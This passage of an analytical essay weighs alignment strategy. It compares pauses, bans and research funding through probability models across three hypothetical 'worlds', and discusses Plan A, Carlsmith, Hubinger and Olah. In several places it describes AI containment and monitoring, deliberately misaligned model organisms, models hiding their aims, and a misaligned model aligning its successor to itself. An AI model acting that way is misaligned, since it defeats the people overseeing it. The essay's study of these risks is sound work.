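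The AI Futures Project, by contrast, has worked out the ambitious option in detail. Its *AI 2040*, also called Plan A, is a recommendation written as a scenario in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. When it appeared in July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026) that a delay would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems superintelligence brings. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he argues that alignment is probably solvable with enough time, but that people won't have that time on the current path.

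Scott Alexander, in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), explains how the delay would work. The two countries take joint control of the supply of AI chips, locate existing chips and move them to data centres both can inspect. From the early 2030s they raise a shared limit on AI's abilities as fast as they safely can. In the mid-2030s they stop at systems about as capable as the greatest human geniuses, and set billions of copies to work on alignment. Nobody has to trust these systems at first, because guards, monitoring and restricted connections keep them inside the data centres. Once people are certain that AI is fully aligned, perhaps around 2040, they give it the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons.

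Most of this suits the divisible-work world, since the pause comes late and there are billions of researchers. In the slow-insight world, having so many researchers would help little. A ten-year delay gives a 28% chance of success if people do the thinking, and 64% if AI that thinks four times as fast does it for the last five years. Alexander allows for the slow-insight case, and would extend the pause to 2100 if the AI systems in charge after 2040 reported that they needed that long to make superintelligence safe.

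He also gives reasons not to pause for much longer before that handover. Arms agreements seldom last, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Inspectors might miss 1.5% of the chips, which could be enough for a secret project to build dangerous AI in somewhat more than a decade. Better chips and algorithms would eventually allow anyone with ordinary academic equipment to do the same. The risk of nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other disasters also continues during a pause. These reasons make a pause of one or two decades more realistic than one of a century, but they don't make alignment quicker, so people will run out of time even with Plan A if the work takes longer than any agreement can last.

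### How a pause can do harm

Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could be worse than none, and some of his reasons are easy to see in the model. If chips and algorithms improve while AI development is on hold, progress may be explosive when it resumes. In the divisible-work world, the eight-year pause before AI researchers exist raised the chance from 84% to 86%. That gain disappears if faster progress afterwards shortens the remaining four years by only two months. If it shortens them to three years, the chance falls to 74%, ten points lower than without the pause.

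An early pause may also make people less willing to pause again when it would do more good, if nothing terrible happens and the first pause seems pointless. In the same world, giving up a later one-year pause loses about seven percentage points, more than three times what the early pause gained.

Other dangers depend on who imposes the pause. A leading company can use part of its lead to pause without a new law, and the pause ends when a rival catches up. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive, though leads are now only a few months long. A government moratorium can last longer, but an exemption for national security could push AI work into the military, where there would be less openness and perhaps less competent alignment research. An international ban could close that loophole if inspectors have enough power, but it is also the most likely to become permanent because development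 could not continue in any country.

These warnings are in some tension, because a pause can hardly be both likely to collapse early and hard to end in the same world. Which is the greater worry depends on how long a pause alignment needs. If an agreement has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it has a 95% chance of surviving the one year needed for even odds of success in the short-deadline world, but only a 40% chance of surviving the 18 years needed in the slow-insight world. A pause that became permanent would be most wasteful in the short-deadline world, where the work is nearly finished after a few years.

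### The case for a very long ban

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go much further in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), calling for a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. The treaty they propose has no end date. Bostrom notes that they nonetheless seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay, and that they suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help people do it safely.

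Such a ban would be a poor choice in the divisible-work world, where it would prevent anyone from building the AI researchers and leave people to do a century of work themselves. In the short-deadline world, it could stop the repairs that are nearly finished. It makes the most sense in a world like the slow-insight one, if AI able to invent the missing theory would already be too dangerous to use. Soares's toy model, with its 25-year chains, describes the same kind of problem.

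In that world the four theorists need 42 extra years for an 84% chance of success. The engineered geniuses would shorten the wait, as faster AI researchers would, but without anyone having to trust an AI. Suppose they take 20 years to grow up and then work twice as fast as ordinary theorists. If they take over from the theorists at that point, reaching an 84% chance takes 34 years in total, 28 more than the original six.

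Even if a ban worked exactly as planned, half of the people alive today would die during those 28 years at Bostrom's death rate, and about 65% would die during 42. People who care mainly about their own survival might accept this if the alternative were a 98% chance of dying within six years, but they would have no reason to if they thought they were in the divisible-work world.

Supporters of the ban and of Plan A therefore disagree mainly about whether AI can do the hardest alignment research before it becomes too dangerous to control. Someone who doubts this could still argue that a ban keeps every option open, since governments that control the pace of development can always restart it slowly. But if agreements don't last, an early ban may use up time when people would have had AI researchers to help them. The date of an agreement makes no difference in the slow-insight world as long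 as people do the thinking, but in the divisible-work world nearly all of the agreement's benefit depends on waiting for the AI researchers. A person who doesn't know which of these worlds we are in should therefore save the agreement for the later stage, unless waiting is too dangerous.

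## Research priorities: what more labour, more time and faster insight buy

A pause delays the deadline, while research funding can reduce the time that alignment needs, either by paying for more researchers or by shortening the steps that must be done in order. How best to spend the money depends on which measure of difficulty one uses.

Anyone who thinks mainly about required effort will want more people and more automation. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, for example, counts the work in person-years. Its author notes that Apollo cost roughly $200 billion in today's money, and considers such a sum expensive but affordable if safe superintelligence required it. The author proposes raising the field's growth from about 20% a year to 50%, which would bring the field 40–80% of the way to a solution in five years, instead of 25–50%. The author still thinks this is too little and also wants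 to gain more time.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind compares using AI for alignment research to hiring people. There is a lot of work, and more workers can do more of it, especially if they are more competent than their employer. A new recruit's work may look good only because the employer is bad at judging it, and Shah thinks such risks are more severe with AI.

The technique threshold suggests funding methods at the level each world requires, such as interpretability in the divisible-work world and a theory of generalisation in the slow-insight world. There may be room for such funding, since *PSA*, a forum post by two people who work on AI safety, points out that little current research is unarguably a direct attempt to align superintelligence. But in the short-deadline world developers already have the right method, so a better one would not address their problem.

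Extra money may help a project that would probably fail without it much more than one that will probably succeed anyway. A funder who followed the deadline measure could overlook this, because the measure seems to favour whatever researchers can finish in time. That funder would pay for the catalogue of patterns in the divisible-work world and ignore a theory that takes 24 years.

### Three kinds of help compared

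Suppose a funder can multiply the researchers by ten, halve the serial time, or obtain one extra year before the deadline. In the short-deadline world, ten times the researchers give

m = 1.9 + 20/2,000 = 1.91 years

chance by the deadline = Φ(log₂(1/1.91)) = Φ(−0.93) = 18%

while half the serial time gives

m = 0.95 + 20/200 = 1.05 years

chance by the deadline = Φ(log₂(1/1.05)) = Φ(−0.07) = 47%

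In the divisible-work world, having ten times as many researchers reduces the median time from two years to 1.1 and raises the chance from 84% to 97%. Halving the year of serial work reduces the median only to 1.5 years and raises the chance to 92%. In the slow-insight world, extra researchers can't speed up the four chains, so the chance stays at 2%, but halving the time the chains take, to 12 years, raises it to 16%.

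The gains in percentage points, beside those already calculated for a one-year pause, are:

| World | Ten times the researchers | Half the serial time | One extra year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-deadline | 2 | 31 | 34 |
| Divisible-work | 13 | 8 | 7 |
| Slow-insight | 0 | 14 | 1.5 |
| Average, if all three are equally likely | 5 | 18 | 14 |

These gains depend on how much the help changes T/m, the ratio of the deadline to the median time needed, and on the chance of success beforehand. Doubling the ratio adds 34 points to a chance of 16% but 14 points to a chance of 2% or 84%, because the bell curve is highest in the middle.

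The deadline measure gives the chance of success before any help, but it doesn't show how much a particular kind of help would change the ratio. Required effort and technique threshold provide neither. Research priorities should follow the gain from help, which no difficulty ranking measures. Two rankings happen to match a column of the table. From easiest to hardest, the deadline ranking orders the worlds by their gain from extra researchers, and the technique ranking does the same for an extra year. No ranking matches the column for halved serial time. A funder who always chose the hardest world would do badly with any of the three measures. By technique or deadline, the hardest is the slow-insight world, where extra researchers achieve nothing. By effort, it is the divisible-work world, where halving the serial time gains least.

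Ryan Greenblatt's remark, quoted by Transformer, that the risk is "very elastic to how much people try" is a claim about how far extra effort would reduce the risk. Two people could agree that the present risk is 75% and still disagree about whether another thousand researchers would reduce it.

The averages depend on how likely each world is. If the other two worlds are equally likely, a funder has to be about 82% sure of the divisible-work world before ten times the researchers is a better choice than half the serial time. Someone who expects AI researchers to do most of the work might be that confident.

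A more serious problem with the 18-point average is that halving the serial time would take a different project in each world. In the short-deadline world, developers need faster rounds of testing and repair. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* suggests training a model to predict whether a proposed fix will work before anyone tries it, and finding quick measurements that predict the results of long experiments. Such shortcuts matter because the automated researchers in that study needed only about half an hour to train a model, whereas harder failures might appear only when a model works on its own for days. Neither would help the four theorists in the slow-insight world think faster. A project that halved the serial time only in the short-deadline world would gain ten points on average, and one that helped only in the slow-insight world would gain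 about five. If each project helps in only one world, the extra year is the best choice, with an average gain of 14 points.

A funder might first try to find out which world is real. It would then do best to choose an extra year in the short-deadline world, ten times the researchers in the divisible-work world and half the serial time in the slow-insight world, for an average gain of 20 points. That is only about two and a half points more than halving the serial time in every world. If no project can halve the serial time, though, knowing the world gains six points more than choosing the extra year everywhere. Knowing the world is therefore worth more when each kind of help suits a particular world.

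### The next person-year

Difficulty is also a poor guide when people know only a very wide range for the effort a problem needs. In such cases, the Global Priorities Project suggests treating every doubling of the total effort as equally likely to bring the solution, up to some largest plausible amount, y. If people have already spent z person-years without success, the chance that one more will solve the problem is about

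1/(z × ln(y/z))

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose that researchers have put 10,000 person-years into alignment, which is about the middle of the range in *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* If the problem might take up to 100,000, the next person-year has a one in 23,000 chance of completing the solution. If it might take up to 10 million, the chance is one in 69,000. Raising the largest plausible difficulty a hundredfold makes the next person-year only a third as useful.

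The amount of work already done can matter more. With a limit of 100,000 person-years and only 1,000 spent so far, the next person-year would have a one in 4,600 chance of success, five times as high as after 10,000. This is a good reason to start on neglected approaches even when they look difficult. But the formula treats every person-year as equal, so following it would mean hiring in the slow-insight world, where hiring fails.

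What other people will do also matters. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing about how to prioritise research, argues that valuing an investment means comparing what happens with it and without it. If AI companies were going to run a million alignment researchers anyway, a donor who paid for them would gain nothing, despite the 13 points in the table.

### What the help costs

The table leaves out the prices of the three kinds of help, which could be very different. Suppose, for illustration, that ten times the researchers cost $1 billion, an extra year costs $10 billion, and halving the serial time costs $20 billion. The average gains per billion dollars are then 4.8, 1.4 and 0.9 points, which reverses the order in the table. Together, the extra researchers and the extra year would raise the average chance by 18 points for $11 billion, the same gain as halving the serial time for $20 billion.

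*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* puts the cost of running an AI researcher at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour its human researchers earn. At 2,000 hours a year, the 100,000 person-years in the divisible-work world would cost $800 million at the AI rate and $30 billion at the human rate. The $4 doesn't include the chips for the experiments, and it comes from research on failures that are easy to measure, so level 6 research would probably cost more.

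If a funder pays AI researchers by the hour, using ten times as many need not cost ten times as much. A million can do the same work as 100,000 in a tenth of the time, for the same total hours. The extra expense is the computing power needed to run them all at once. But extra human staff in the short-deadline world would be idle for most of the year. Hiring another 1,800 people there would cost about $540 million at $150 an hour and add less than two points.

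The harm from taking an extra year is harder to estimate than the expense of more labour or faster insight, because much of it falls on people who would have benefited from an earlier launch. A rival may also make the delay impossible. A small research group may therefore be right to work on something within its means that brings a modest gain, even if a government should work on securing the extra year.

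### Soares and work that cannot be hurried

Nate Soares thinks serial research is the bottleneck, so the slow-insight world fits his view best. As a rule of thumb, he expects that researchers can easily divide up work close to observing current systems, but not work that needs a new theoretical framework. He would like more people to study agent foundations, the theory of what goals and agency are. His *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* calls the prospects for aligning AI smarter than people "quite dim" without some science of artificial minds.

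Even in the slow-insight world, starting on the theory a year earlier adds only 1.5 points. Funding theory early is worthwhile there mainly if it shortens the chains or starts many independent attempts, one of which might succeed by luck.

Soares could fairly object that the table assumes four theorists are already at work, one on each part. If nobody were working on one of the parts, the chance of success would be zero, and a researcher who took on that part would add the whole 2%. He could add that very few people do this kind of work. But he doesn't want everyone to do it, because he doubts that agent foundations will succeed and would not want humanity to rely on it alone.

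He would probably object more strongly to the assumption that research leaves the deadline unchanged. *AI as a science* argues that most research that helps people direct an AI's aims probably also helps them make it more capable. In the short-deadline world, halving the serial time achieves nothing if the same discoveries bring the deadline forward by about five and a half months. In the slow-insight world, the gain disappears if the deadline moves from six years to three.

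This concern applies to theory too. Soares thinks unusual research is less likely than mainstream research to speed up AI, but could speed it up much more if it does. He is more comfortable with the theorists partly because they don't publish record-breaking AI systems and are less likely to release a dangerous advance. That depends on the habits of a small group, and a much larger, better-funded group might not keep them.

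### Carlsmith's case for automation

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), makes a detailed case for putting AI to work on the problem. He used to ask how hard it would be for people alone to align a superintelligence, and now thinks this was the wrong question. He would aim first for what he calls an "alignment MVP", an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. (MVP stands for "minimum viable product", the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use.)

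He argues that building an alignment MVP can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, because an aligned superintelligence would itself be one. So if people could solve alignment alone, they could also build an MVP and have its help with the rest. They might succeed this way even if they would have failed alone.

The plan depends on people being able to judge the AI's work. Carlsmith thinks they are best at this when there is a score to improve, and still fairly good in sciences such as biology and physics, where experiments can correct a mistaken interpretation. They are much worse at judging philosophy or predictions about the distant future, where they can rely only on thinking and arguing. Much alignment research resembles ordinary experimental science, so he would automate that part first. The automated researchers could then test ways to evaluate conceptual work, such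 as having AI systems debate one another, and study what goes on inside the models that produce it.

The divisible-work world fits this plan best, but Carlsmith could reasonably object to the calculation that extra researchers add nothing in the slow-insight world. The calculation holds serial time fixed regardless of the number of researchers, but he expects experimental research to produce AI systems that can do conceptual work. Suppose ten times as many researchers spend three years building AI theorists that think twice as fast as people, while human theorists work on the theory. If the AI theorists then continue that work for the remaining three years, the theory receives 3 + 2 × 3 = 9 years of consecutive work in six years, and the chance rises from 2% to 8%.

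More time would also help, and Carlsmith doesn't present automation as a substitute for it. He warns that trying to do a great deal of alignment research during an explosion in AI capabilities would be extremely dangerous. Even developers with a trustworthy AI researcher could fail by giving it too little time or computing power.

Bowkis and colleagues are less confident that people can judge even the experimental work. They distinguish "crisp" tasks, such as writing code for an experiment, from "fuzzy" ones, such as deciding what the experiment shows about a different model. Research that looks crisp contains many fuzzy decisions, and an AI may make mistakes that no human colleague would, such as giving a test for scheming a file name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested.

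Their research suggestions aim to make the results of automated work easier to check. One is to have an AI replace a huge collection of studies with a few new ones containing the most important information. A second AI would try to predict the original studies' conclusions from the new ones, and its success would measure how much information the new studies preserved. Another suggestion is to have non-experts use AI help to judge work that experts can grade reliably, as a small model of people supervising superhuman research. These projects add no researchers and save no serial time directly, so the table shows no gain from them. But without reliable checking, the 13-point gain from more AI researchers may not be real.

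### Hubinger's agenda

Evan Hubinger also wants to automate alignment research, but in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* he gives four reasons for people to work on the hard parts themselves:

- AI researchers will probably still need a lot of human help when they reach the hard parts.
- Aligning the AI researchers may itself require solutions to some of those parts.
- People who have not worked on the hard parts won't know what they need an AI researcher to do, or how well it is doing it.
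- There may be no time to do everything at the end.

There is some evidence that automated researchers don't need human help on easier problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, those that started from experienced people's ideas did about as well as those that chose their own direction. But they could test their fixes against benchmarks, whereas the problems that worry Hubinger are hard because people can't reliably tell whether a fix has worked.

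His research programme aims largely to obtain such feedback. He values interpretability because a more capable model can get better at behaving well in tests without necessarily getting better at hiding its thoughts. He also wants more "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately misalign so they know what a good test should find. He thinks the next ones should come from training on long tasks in the outside world, such as running a business, which may reward a model for gaining resources and power. In early 2024 he put the chance that this kind of training would lead to catastrophe at 20–25%, and he still considers it the most worrying possibility. Finally, he wants a science of generalisation that can predict what a training method will produce, because developers may eventually have to get alignment right without being able to check the result.

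Most of this suits the divisible-work world, where capable models hide their aims and AI researchers arrive later. Doing half of the final year's integration work in advance, for example by deciding how to test a deception detector, would raise the chance there from 84% to 92%. Researchers can also gain time without a pause by using model organisms to study a problem before it appears in ordinary models. Model organisms would be less useful in the slow-insight world because of the sharp left turn.

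Hubinger would object to assuming that the AI researchers are trustworthy. A commenter argued to him that each aligned model could help to align the next, slightly more capable one. Hubinger agreed that this might work, but replied that a misaligned model could be dangerous even if it couldn't take over the world, because it could help to design its successor and align that successor to itself. He also thinks the difference in intelligence between successive models will grow, because steady exponential progress adds more each time. If he is right, the work needed for each new model may also grow, and the supply of AI researchers would have to grow even faster to keep up.

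### Olah's present margin

*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* reports Chris Olah's advice on what to research when we don't know how hard alignment is. He would support any method beyond the "present margin of safety research", meaning one that people would not otherwise work on and that reduces the risk in at least some scenarios. This is close to choosing by gains, since it depends on what additional research would change.

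The advice fits the divisible-work world best, because moving beyond the level 2 and 3 methods in use when he gave it could provide the interpretability needed there. In the short-deadline world, developers already use the right method but need to speed up routine retraining and testing, which a funder looking for a new method might overlook. In the slow-insight world, progress from level 5 to level 7 would still leave developers without a solution.

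Olah could fairly reply that a funder needs his advice only when unsure which world is real. Even then, not every new method is worth supporting. Sammy Martin worries that an inadequate method can make a system look aligned, hide its faults and make it more useful, which would speed up AI development. Suppose a new interpretability method does as much good in the divisible-work world as ten times the researchers, and none in the other two. If it also brings the deadline forward by two months in every world, it still adds about two points to the average chance. If it brings the deadline forward by six months, it lowers the average by about one point, even though it still helps in the divisible-work world.
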